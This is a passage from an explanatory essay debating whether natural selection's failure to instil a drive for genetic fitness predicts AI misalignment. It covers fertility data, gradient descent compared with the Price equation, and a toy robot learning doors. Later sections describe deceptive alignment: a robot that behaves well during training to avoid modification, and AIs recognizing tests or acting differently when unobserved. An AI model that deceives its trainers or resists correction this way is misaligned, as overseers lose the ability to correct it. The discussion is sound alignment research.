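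One commenter countered Soares's offer of death and replacement by a fitness optimizer by pointing to soldiers who die for their families. Soldiers do sacrifice themselves for people who share their genes, but they also love those people. The offer keeps the genetic benefit but removes the love, and few people would find it attractive.

A more general objection is that answers to imaginary offers are poor evidence. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have good reason to deny it, because admitting it would put off partners and friends. They might even believe their own denial. How people respond to real opportunities is therefore better evidence.

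Both sides repeatedly cite sperm donation. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children, and one commenter on Sotala's post estimated that the typical male reader was passing up a more than hundredfold increase in fitness. The opportunity is smaller than it sounds, because sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, according to a commenter who looked into it, and customers pass over many of the donors who are accepted. But banks generally have to pay donors, whereas men would pay the banks if they wanted above all to spread their genes.

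Sotala explains the lack of interest in sperm banks by noting that they did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured a desire to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since they argue that old drives do not automatically extend to new ways of serving fitness.

A few people do try hard to have many descendants. Cannell and TekhneMakre agree that the most prolific sperm donors are probably among them, and TekhneMakre would add some women who choose to have a dozen children. Cannell notes that some men have broken the law to father more children. But another commenter said that fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm did not spend their fortunes on surrogate mothers, as someone truly maximizing their number of descendants would have.

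Cannell also thinks that many people in the past, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, consciously pursued something close to IGF. These cases disprove the claim that no human seeks fitness. But Premise 2 is about what people usually want, so it matters more that such people are rare than that they exist.

### Contraception and the number of children

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that humans broke with fitness when modern technology, including contraception, arrived. Cannell replies in a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that forms of condom are at least 5,000 years old, and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. He suspects that humans have always had some such knowledge.

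Sotala adds that people could always limit their families by killing or neglecting infants. He cites anthropologists who found that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of the 141 newborns in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia were killed. Foragers also have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, for whom a child soon becomes a useful worker. Sotala concludes that humans evolved to weigh having children against other things, depending on their circumstances, and that people in rich countries still do.

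This evidence weakens the case for a sudden break, but it doesn't show that nothing changed. A mother who can carry only one small child on the move may raise more surviving children by spacing them out, so small forager families could result from drives that still served fitness. One commenter also stressed that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already endured the danger and physical strain of pregnancy. Contraception lets people have sex without going through pregnancy, so it has had a large effect on birth rates.

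Women worldwide now have about 2.25 children each, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. In 1950 they had almost 5, as Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* reports. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The rate is 5.9 in Somalia and Chad, but 1.5 to 1.6 in the United States, Britain and France, 1 in China, and 0.8 in South Korea. At South Korea's rate, 100 people of one generation are replaced by about 38 in the next and 15 in the one after that, a much steeper decline than gene A's 5.5% loss per generation.

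Africa is the only region clearly above replacement, with 4.0 births per woman, according to the Pew Research Center. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in an August 2026 paper that humanity had probably fallen below replacement for the first time, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. They put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

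Birth rates are an imperfect test of premise 2. More children now survive, so the fall in births since 1950 exaggerates the fall in the number who grow up. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, only 22% of respondents had no children and wanted none. But richer people generally have fewer children than poorer people, although they could afford more. That is much easier to explain if children are one of several things people value than if people mainly want to leave as many descendants as they can.

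Some commenters expect selection to correct the decline in fertility, because people who strongly want children will have more of them and pass on any genes that contribute to that desire. Cultures with large families may also grow at the expense of others. This would take many generations, and there is little sign of it so far. Fertility that has fallen below replacement has tended to stay low, especially once it reaches 1.5 children per woman or less, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025).

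### What would count as close enough

Premise 2 therefore holds for most people, though they have not abandoned reproduction altogether. Soares makes the harder claim that an AI that valued human good only as much as humans value inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) would produce a bad future, because small differences in values grow under hard optimization.

Turner thinks this argument proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself that differs only in wanting to spend $40 a month on coffee. If hard optimization magnified every difference in goals, he and his copy would become serious enemies as soon as either gained great power, which seems absurd. This difference is harmless because coffee costs little, the copy soon has enough of it, and the two agree about everything else.

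A simple calculation shows how Turner's case differs from the one Soares fears. Suppose an AI divides its resources between human welfare, which it gives 1% of the weight, and another aim, which it gives 99%. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the last, its best plan gives humans nothing, because each unit counts 99 times as much when spent on the other aim. If value instead grows logarithmically with the resources spent on each aim, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, its best plan gives humans exactly 1%. For an AI that controlled many stars, 1% could support an enormous and prosperous civilization. So the same 1% weight can lead to extinction or abundance, depending on whether the AI's other desires can be satisfied.

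This calculation assumes that the AI places some value on human welfare itself. Humans mostly value IGF indirectly, by caring a great deal about sex, food and children, which used to go along with it. An AI might similarly care about signs of human happiness that went along with real happiness in training. Giving those signs more weight would not help people if the AI found an easier way to produce them than making people happy. Soares makes this point with the term "goodness-condoms".

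People in this debate also disagree about how good a future must be to count as a success. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* guessed that a future run by humans would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have "wanted", and considered that a failure. Cannell would consider it a success, just as he would not say that someone with $100 billion had failed to get rich because the theoretical maximum was $100 trillion. He counts an outcome as a failure only if it is close to extinction, and would accept a future with a few million surviving humans as a partial success. Soares asks whether the future would be good, which is a much higher standard, so the fact that humans have survived does little to answer him.

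Cannell's optimism also depends on power remaining divided. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he imagines one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on human fitness. He accepts that the equivalent risk from a single dominant AI would be high. He thinks a large population of AIs would be safer because their departures from human values would tend to cancel out. That would work if the departures were independent, but AIs trained by similar methods on similar data could well share them.

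## What gradient descent adjusts and what natural selection adjusts

Premise 3 is that AI training resembles natural selection in whatever made humans depart from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Quintin Pope mainly objects that selection adjusts the instructions for building a learner, whereas gradient descent adjusts what the learner has learned. If he is right, selection never acted on human values as directly as developers can act on the workings of a network, and its failure to make people want IGF is only weak evidence that developers will fail too.

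### Three levels of a learning system

Pope divides every existing learning system, whether animal or AI, into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies stored learning to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

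The connectome is the pattern of connections between a brain's neurons, including how strong each connection is. Activations are the temporary signals a brain or neural network produces in response to a particular situation.

Training code specifies how a network's layers connect, how to calculate the loss and how to change the weights in response. The genome similarly determines which brain regions grow, which experiences count as rewarding and how connections change with use. Neither contains much of what the brain or network will eventually learn. Facts about French history, for example, are in neither the genome nor the training code.

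Natural selection works on the top level. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes how this happens over one generation. The animals collectively go through many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, their learning is lost, but differences in how many offspring they had slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation. Gradient descent works on the middle level. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training program changes the weights that produced it.

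Pope allows that the genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. It also influences values through the reward circuitry, which makes some things much easier to love than others. But he argues that this influence is indirect, so once you know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and experiences, you learn nothing more about that person's values from the evolutionary history behind them.

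In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compared the genome to source code, evolution to the engineers who write it, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained system. He expected people to keep writing learning algorithms themselves, because automated search is best at finding programs that need little computation but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had a complicated learning method, and people wrote all of it except perhaps some numerical settings. Byrnes still expected very difficult inner alignment problems, whether people or an automated search designed the learner.

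An online discussion titled *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* likewise compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, and lifetime learning to the training loop. It points out that what people value differs both from what would maximize their IGF and from what would maximize their future reward. An AI's values could similarly differ from its creators' intentions and from what scores best in training. So even if Pope has matched the levels correctly, a mismatch can arise at the level where gradient descent works. One participant nevertheless expects the gap between an AI's values and its creators' intentions to be much smaller than the gap between human values and IGF.

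Others do treat gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution, as Buckman does in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. This has some basis, because a language model can learn during a conversation while its weights stay the same, for example by picking up the rule of an invented code from a few samples. Its weights would then correspond to a genome and the conversation to a lifetime. However, a language model's weights already contain its vocabulary, its facts and most of its skills before the conversation begins, whereas a newborn knows almost nothing. The comparison would be closer if future systems did most of their learning after training.

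Gradient descent's access to a network can also be less direct than Pope's table suggests. Developers often train a chatbot using a second network, called a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, a role similar to that of inherited reward circuitry in a brain. The training program still changes the chatbot's own weights, but it does so to make high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

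### The two updates in symbols

For a network with many weights, the single-weight step of gradient descent becomes

**w** ← **w** − η∇*L*(**w**)

where **w** is the list of weights, η is the step size and ∇*L* is the gradient, a list containing the slope of the loss for each weight. A method called backpropagation finds all the slopes together by working backwards through the network from the error. If the network has 400 billion weights, each step therefore comes with 400 billion separate instructions, one for each weight.

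The corresponding equation for selection is due to George Price, who published it in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of any trait *z* from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *z*)/*W̄* + E(*W*δ)/*W̄*

*W* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and *W̄* is the average of *W*. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *z*), measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more offspring. In the last term, δ is the difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E is the average over all parents.

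Suppose two foragers can each recognize 10 edible plants and raise one child each, while two others can each recognize 20 and raise three each. (To keep the sums simple, each child has only one parent.) The parents know 15 plants on average. If each child knew exactly what its parent knew, the children would know 17.5 on average. The difference, 2.5, is the first term of the equation.

But suppose the better-informed foragers just happened to grow up where there were more plants, and all the children start from nothing in the same place and learn 15. The last term is then −2.5, which cancels the first, and the average doesn't change. Now suppose instead that the better-informed foragers had genes that made them more curious. Their children will tend to learn more too, so the average rises. Even then, selection has made curiosity more common and has not written a single plant into the genome.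 (Children can also learn about plants from their parents, but that is teaching, not selection on genes.)

Russell Lande's 1979 equation looks more like gradient descent:

Δ**z̄** = **G**∇ln *W̄*

Here **z̄** is a list of average traits, and the gradient shows how the logarithm of average fitness would change with each of them. **G** records how much heritable variation the population has in each trait and how the traits vary together. The equation holds if, roughly speaking, traits follow a bell curve and an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. The population then moves toward higher average fitness, and **G** takes the place of the step size. If a trait has no heritable variation, its entries in **G** are all zero, and selection can't change it, however useful a change would be.

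### Selection as an approximate gradient step

The resemblance goes further. Selection can approximate gradient descent without anyone calculating a slope.

Suppose a program makes a mutant copy of a network by adding a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It keeps the mutant if the error falls and discards it otherwise. Each mutation moves the network partly along the slope of the error and partly across it. If mutations are small enough, only the movement along the slope affects the error, so the program keeps the mutations that move downhill, regardless of their sideways movement. Over many trials the sideways movements cancel out, and the network moves straight downhill by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per trial.

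This average is the same on steep and gentle slopes, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes. Clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of each step, is therefore a closer match. Whitelam (2026) derived this result in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* for an algorithm that compares one parent with several mutants and keeps the best. When mutations are small, the algorithm performs clipped gradient descent plus random noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) showed that a class of algorithms based on the Gillespie-Orr mutational landscape, a biological model of evolution, is formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Buckman concludes that backpropagation is just a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update that selection makes.

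Backpropagation finds the downhill direction in one pass, which makes it far more efficient than the program's mutations. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation moves about 1,000σ sideways, while the average gain downhill is 0.4σ. On an even slope, the program needs about 3 million trials before it has moved farther downhill than sideways.

These proofs also simplify biology. They typically assume that a genome's fitness never changes, that genes vary continuously and that mutations are small. But DNA has discrete letters, and an organism's fitness depends partly on what the rest of its population is doing. The noise also differs. In SGD, it comes from which examples happen to be in each sample, so if two weights always respond to the same feature, the noise pushes them in the same direction, whereas random mutations can push them in opposite directions. The two processes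 may therefore settle on different solutions when several are equally good.

But even an exact equivalence would not answer Pope's argument, because the equations describe how a search changes a set of adjustable numbers, whatever those numbers control. In the evolution of brains, the numbers control how a learner grows, and the learner's values depend on what happens to it afterwards, whereas in a neural network the numbers control behaviour directly.

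Engineers can now apply an evolutionary method to the level that gradient descent normally adjusts. Since 2025 several groups have fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by evolution strategies. The program makes *N* copies of a model, adds different random noise **ε**ᵢ to the weights of each copy, and gives each copy a score *R*ᵢ for how much better or worse than average it does at a task. It then updates the original weights:

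**w** ← **w** + (α/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ**ε**ᵢ

where α sets the step size. The weights move towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly. This looks like evolution, but it belongs with gradient descent in Pope's table because it changes the weights themselves. Conversely, when engineers run an automated search for the best number of layers, they are adjusting something closer to a genome. Pope's argument implies that models trained on the same task by gradient descent and by evolution strategies should have more in common with each other than either has with a product of natural selection. Researchers could test part of this by comparing how the two models behave in new conditions.

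*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, accepts the usual comparison between genes and weights but argues that they tend to build different things. A gene and the neurons it helps build can act repeatedly throughout a life, so one mutation can add a structure, such as reward circuitry, that repeatedly evaluates and improves behaviour. A standard language model uses each weight only once to produce each word or part of a word, so a network that considered one plan after another before producing a word would need separate machinery for each round. The post concludes that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a hidden search for the best way to achieve some goal, and that language models' values should be more relaxed than a relentless maximizer's.

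This argument has two weaknesses. First, gradient descent changes all the weights together at every step, although it calculates each slope as if the other weights were fixed. The post describes it as improving one weight at a time, which would make it hard to build machinery whose parts depend on one another. Second, a language model can loop by reading what it has written and continuing from there, as newer models do when they reason at length before answering. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each piece of text it produces. A repeated search could run through the written reasoning even if it couldn't fit into a single pass through the network.

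### The information bottleneck

Yudkowsky argues that gradient descent's wider information bottleneck makes matters worse, and he starts by estimating how much of the genome specifies the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which gives a total of 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest specifies how to wire the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes.

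An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, so 7.5 megabytes comes to one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. The genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it has to supply rules for growing and changing them. Yudkowsky's percentages are rough guesses, but this conclusion would hold even if the whole genome were devoted to wiring the brain, because there would still be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

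Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That is more than 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for brain wiring. Gradient descent also stores information much faster than natural selection. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that selection among our ancestors could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight for each new batch of text.

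Yudkowsky thinks the genome's limited capacity for information forced natural selection to reuse existing machinery, and that some human kindness came from this. Our ancestors gained from doing favours for people who might return them, so they needed to know what other people liked. Their brains already predicted other people partly by imagining being in their position. A small change to the wiring could make some of the imagined feeling real, so that someone who sees a rock fall on another person's foot winces too. This change needs very little genetic information, and it makes people actually care about each other to some extent.

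A network has room to learn friendly behaviour pattern by pattern, so it needs such shortcuts less, and Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce stranger results than selection did. He and Soares guess in their supplement that the language models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures among them. By August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less shallow. They also note that selection can try entirely different ways of constructing an organism, an advantage over gradient descent, which only adjusts the numbers in a fixed framework.

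Pope replies that he sees no particular reason to expect selection to favor simple solutions more than gradient descent does. If someone trained one network by gradient descent and another by simulated evolution, he wouldn't have a strong expectation about which would learn the simpler function. Gradient descent already has a strong tendency to find simple functions, even when the network has room for complicated ones. Without that tendency, a large network could memorize its training examples and do badly on everything else. Pope thinks the size of the genome matters less than the fact that evolution adjusted a learning process, while gradient descent adjusts a finished network's thinking.

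He is right that Yudkowsky's comparison is indirect. The 7.5 megabytes limit the complexity of the inherited learning process, but the mind that develops from it can become as complicated as its experience allows. A person can learn thousands of local customs, for example. Yudkowsky could answer that the inherited part contains the wiring for sympathy, which he thinks networks will lack. But the size limit explains only why that wiring is simple. It doesn't show that gradient descent will lead to something worse, since caring about people might also be a compact way for a network to predict and produce helpful behaviour. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee a good result, because heading for green doors is simpler than understanding what a post room is.

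### When the training data fit two goals

Matthew Gray, who posts on LessWrong as Vaniver, raised a problem that finer control doesn't solve. Suppose developers want a network to learn a function *g*, but another function *f* gives the same answers on every training example. Gradient descent then gets no signal favoring *g*, and the difference may appear only when the network encounters something new, as ice cream was for human taste buds. Gray argues that even a designer who knows exactly what they want can communicate it to the network only through examples, and may not realize which rival functions those examples need to rule out.

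A network with two weights is enough to show this. Imagine that the delivery robot gives every door a score and goes through the door with the highest one. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the door leads to the post room and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the door is green and 0 if it isn't. The robot's score for a door is

*y* = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂

where *a* and *b* are its weights. The engineers train it only on doors that are green and lead to the post room, with a target score of 1. Both features are therefore always 1, and the loss is

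*L* = (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error on the training data. The pair (1, 0) makes the robot care only about post rooms, (0, 1) makes it care only about green doors, and (3, −2) makes it like post rooms and dislike green doors.

The slope of the loss is 2(*a* + *b* − 1) for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first step takes them to (0.2, 0.2), the second to (0.32, 0.32) and the third to (0.392, 0.392). They approach (0.5, 0.5), where the error and both slopes are zero, and training stops. The program had complete access to both weights and calculated every slope exactly, but nothing in the data indicated which weight should be larger.

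In a building where the green door leads to a broom cupboard and the post room has a brown door, the robot gives both doors a score of 0.5 and can't choose between them. If training had started at (0, 0.2), it would have ended at (0.4, 0.6), because training changes both weights equally and so preserves the difference between them. The robot would then go to the cupboard. Its choice depends on the starting weights, and no one could tell this from its perfect training score.

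The same problem would arise under natural selection, with a slight difference. Once a population had reached zero error, a mutation that raised *a* and lowered *b* by the same amount would leave the error at zero, so the population could drift by chance along the line of perfect solutions, whereas gradient descent stays at the first one it reaches. Nothing in either process directs it toward the point on the line that the engineers prefer.

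The engineers can fix the robot by showing it green doors that lead to cupboards, with a target of 0. Now *b* has to be 0, and the original examples then require *a* to be 1. If half of the training examples are new, gradient descent moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.99, 0.01) in roughly 100 steps. If only one example in 1,000 is new, the weights still move toward (1, 0) but take about 40,000 steps to get as close. So a few well-chosen examples can determine the right solution, although training may have to repeat them many times.

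Engineers have an advantage over natural selection because they can deliberately collect examples that separate two features. Nobody arranged ancestral environments so that sweetness and nutrition would sometimes occur separately. Engineers don't always have to know every competing feature in advance. Suppose 1,000 features always occur together in training. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each of them a weight of 0.001. If the engineers add a single example in which the post room appears without any of the other 999 features, the post-room weight goes to 1 and all the others go to 0. Varying the colours, furniture and floor plans of the training buildings comes close to this, because it separates features that the engineers never noticed were occurring together.

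Varying the training situations can't separate features that occur together in every situation engineers can create. Yudkowsky's worry about testing an AI only where it can do no serious harm is an example. In training, doing what the developers want and doing what avoids correction may always call for the same action. Developers can try to separate the two by building scenarios in which the AI seems to be unobserved, but a capable AI may recognize these as tests. Direct access to the weights doesn't give developers an example in which the two call for different actions.

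Gradient descent also leaves some weights unchanged. Suppose the robot's score includes a third weight, *c*, for doors with a red cross, and no door in training has a red cross. The slope for *c* is the error multiplied by a feature that is always 0 in training, so the slope is always 0 and *c* keeps its starting value. If that value was 1.2, a robot with the right weights for everything else would still score the first-aid room above the post room.

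Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan from an AI, because it could reuse the circuitry behind the plan for something more useful. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which makes weights with no use fade away. If the robot's training program shrank its weights by 0.1% a step, *c* would fall from 1.2 to less than 0.01 in 5,000 steps. But this works only on circuitry that has no other use. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the neurons a language model would need for a murder plot might also help it predict the plots of murder mysteries. Training would then tend to preserve the ability to plan a murder, though not necessarily any inclination to commit one.

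## Whether the learner had a concept of the goal during training

Unlike the delivery robot with two weights, which could detect post rooms, ancestral humans could not detect inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), because nobody had thought of it yet. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that selection was therefore very unlikely to make people value IGF, however easy or hard it is in general to give a learner a particular value. If he is right, the human case is weak evidence about what happens when developers train a network that already has a concept of what they want.

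### Why selection could not favour valuing IGF

Nothing in ancestral life would have led anyone to the abstract idea of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), so nobody valued it, and selection had no variation in how much people valued it to act on. In the Price equation, let *W* be fitness and *z* be how strongly a person values IGF. Everyone's *z* was zero, so Cov(*W*, *z*) was zero too, no matter how many children anyone had.

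The equation's last term leaves one way for a desire for IGF to arise, since a mutation can make a child differ from its parents. But the child would need an inborn concept of IGF as well as the desire. The concept alone would use up brain tissue for no benefit, and the desire would have no object without the concept. If each change arose independently in one birth in a million, both would arise together in one birth in a trillion.

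*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already made a similar point in terms of description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. Early humans could taste food and feel pain, so a few genes could specify a liking for one and an aversion to the other, and experience would fill in the rest. They could not perceive DNA or how their actions affected its spread, so genes for valuing inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) would have had to contain a whole model of these things, with no help from experience. The same passage notes that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect, although MIRI funded the research and the paper uses human evolution as its introductory example. A footnote calls the example an "evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny.

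Hubinger and colleagues also argue that pursuing IGF would be hard even for someone who had the concept. A child who cared only about IGF would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans may not have had the brainpower to trace every such consequence, but a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without doing so.

In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky explains the human outcome in much the same way, using a dislike of rotten food as his example. So the two sides largely agree about why selection gave humans a collection of drives. They disagree about whether other causes will lead AI training to produce such a collection too.

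Alex Turner applies the argument to a single learner, in a message that Pope quotes. Turner thinks values form when reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A child who thinks about a lollipop, gets it and enjoys it may come to value lollipops. Someone who never thinks about IGF can't come to value it in this way, even if their descendants later learn about it. Turner's condition is stricter than Pope's, because reward reinforces a concept only if the learner is using it when the reward arrives.

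Corrective examples fix the robot's goal only if it can detect the post room. Suppose it has no post-room detector, so *x*₁ is always 0. The slope for *a* is then also always 0, and training changes only *b*. On the original doors *b* rises to 1, and the robot earns a perfect score by heading for green doors. The engineers then make half of the examples green doors that lead to cupboards, with a target of 0. Both kinds of door look identical to this robot, so the best it can do is *b* = 0.5, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25 that further training can't reduce. With a detector, the same examples take the weights to (1, 0). The robot with a detector still needs these examples, because training on the original doors alone left its weights at (0.5, 0.5).

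### Concepts that language models bring to their training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of human writing. People often write about lies, promises, injuries and favours, and a model that can tell a lie from a mistake will predict the next line of a story better. By the time developers train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model already has concepts of honesty, harm and what people want. By contrast, humans worked out inclusive genetic fitness long after selection had shaped their drives.

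This difference predicts that training on honest answers can attach a model's values to honesty, and that further examples can correct them if they first attach to something else. It doesn't predict that they will end up attached to honesty, because pretraining also supplies concepts of sounding honest, pleasing whoever rates the answer and passing a test. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made this point in terms of description length. A better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, so the intended goal gains an advantage only if its description becomes shorter relative to those of its rivals. Suppose a network has about a million concepts. Picking out any one of them takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, whereas defining honesty from scratch would take vastly more. But "what people want" and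 "what people will approve of" both take 20 bits, so the shorter descriptions favor neither.

Human evolution offers a rough test of how much the missing concept explains, because ancestral people did have a concept of their own children. A reader of the explainer *Inner alignment* observed that many young men want as much sex as possible but not as many children as possible, although their brains can easily represent "my kids". Something besides a missing concept must explain this. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex and loving the children who resulted were probably enough for people to reproduce successfully, so a separate desire for many children would have added little.

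In a comment on Pope's post, Oliver Sourbut objects that people care a good deal about lineage, legacy and descendants. Sourbut doubts that Pope's account explains why, and doubts that evolution was bound to fail. This example is reasonably consistent with that of the young men. Almost nobody came to value IGF, which ancestral people had no concept of, while most people came to value children, which they did have a concept of, though less single-mindedly than a fitness maximizer would. That is roughly what one would expect if having the concept matters a lot but isn't sufficient. The comparison is loose, because children also reward their parents directly, for example by smiling at them, and gene frequencies don't.

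IGF would also have been hard to instil because, as Belrose pointed out, feedback about it is rare and mostly arrives after a lifetime has ended, whereas people get frequent feedback about food, love and sex. She concludes that evolution suggests alignment should be easy, because selection relied on values that are easy to learn. Wei Dai, another commenter on Pope's post, drew the more pessimistic lesson that if alignment is too hard, one should settle for an easier target. Selection also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would cause a global catastrophe. Developers avoid the problem of rare, delayed feedback when they train a chatbot not to lie, because they can give feedback on every answer, but they still face it when they care about an AI's effect on a country over fifty years.

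Wei Dai also asked how developers would ensure that an AI learned the correct version of a value such as "doing what is right", when people have many competing ideas of it and even professional philosophers find it mysterious or dispute it. Suppose someone in 1750 had trained a network on the moral judgements of respectable Europeans, some of which endorsed slavery. The concept "what respectable Europeans approve of" would have fitted every example, while "what is right" would have fitted only the correct judgements, so training would have favoured the first. This would have happened even if the network had already learned the better concept from reading opponents of slavery. Developers today can't be sure that their own judgements contain no comparable errors. Pope's argument is therefore much stronger for plain concepts, such as telling someone whether the post has arrived, than for contested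 ones.

### Understanding a goal without adopting it

MIRI researchers can reply to Pope with Soares's observation that humans now understand inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and still don't pursue it. Someone can understand a goal without having it, just as a historian can explain what a Viking raider considered honourable without wanting to act that way.

However, Turner's account predicts the same result. Human drives were in place long before Hamilton's work, and nobody rewards children for reasoning about gene frequencies. The example shows that a concept that is learned late and never rewarded doesn't displace existing values. It would be a good comparison for an AI that worked out what its developers wanted only after they had finished training it. Humans provide no evidence about whether a goal takes hold when the learner has the concept throughout training and is rewarded for acting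 on it.

More troublingly, the learner might acquire some other goal first. Hubinger and colleagues expect this because a proxy is simpler to pursue. A learner that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the real objective may also have to predict how the proxy affects the objective. Gradient descent favors only changes that improve performance given what the network can already do, so the network would tend to learn to pursue the proxy first. More training might then correct the goal, or it might only improve the learner's understanding of what training rewards.

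Their example of the second outcome is a robot that runs the same task five times. Its designers reward it for reaching corner A, but it aims to reach corner B as often as possible. They can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, they don't modify it, and it reaches B in the other three. A robot that understands this will therefore behave perfectly until training ends. To behave this way, it must have a goal that extends beyond the next modification, know roughly what training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to pass. Its goal then barely affects its score, so training does little to change the goal.

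Ancestral humans could not have deceived natural selection like this, because they had no idea what it favoured. Their ignorance may have made them more trustworthy. Alexander suggested to Yudkowsky that bats were not intelligent enough to use a rule with the exception "unless I get caught", so selection gave them simple inhibitions, and that humans might still have similar ones. A language model is trained on text about cheating, inspections and AI training, so it has the concepts for both the rule and the exception. The difference Pope points out therefore removes one cause of mismatch, the lack of a concept of the goal, but makes deception possible.

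How much this matters depends partly on what a network learns first. Hubinger and colleagues describe a safe outcome in which training makes the learner's goal point to its own model of the objective. They doubt that this will be common, because a learner that has such a model and meets the other conditions for deception will probably have begun to deceive. But one of those conditions is a long-term goal. If language models learn concepts of human wishes in pretraining, before they have any lasting goals, then training could attach their goals to those concepts while they have no other goal to protect. That order is plausible for a chatbot but less certain for a model that developers go on to train on long tasks, where new goals could form in a network that already understands how training works.

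### The exchange over GPT-4

In late 2023, a long argument took place over the difference between knowing human values and caring about them. Barnett had written that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI researchers think alignment somewhat easier than they had before. He argued that GPT-4 gave people a function they could consult, one that judged outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. This took more than understanding human values, because an AI that understood them might still lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave sensible answers when asked. Barnett expressly did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI researchers had expected AI to fail to understand them.

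Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a pretty realistic fictional depiction of AI, and said the first problem was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about. GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, so Barnett did not expect it or its successors to fail this way.

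Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it would have to get into the AI's preferences, which is far harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work at all. Barnett objected that he had already disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out ideas that remain good when something very powerful optimizes for them, not answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does.

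Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. This is important to Pope's argument because it means that models acquired the concepts while developers could still retrain those models.

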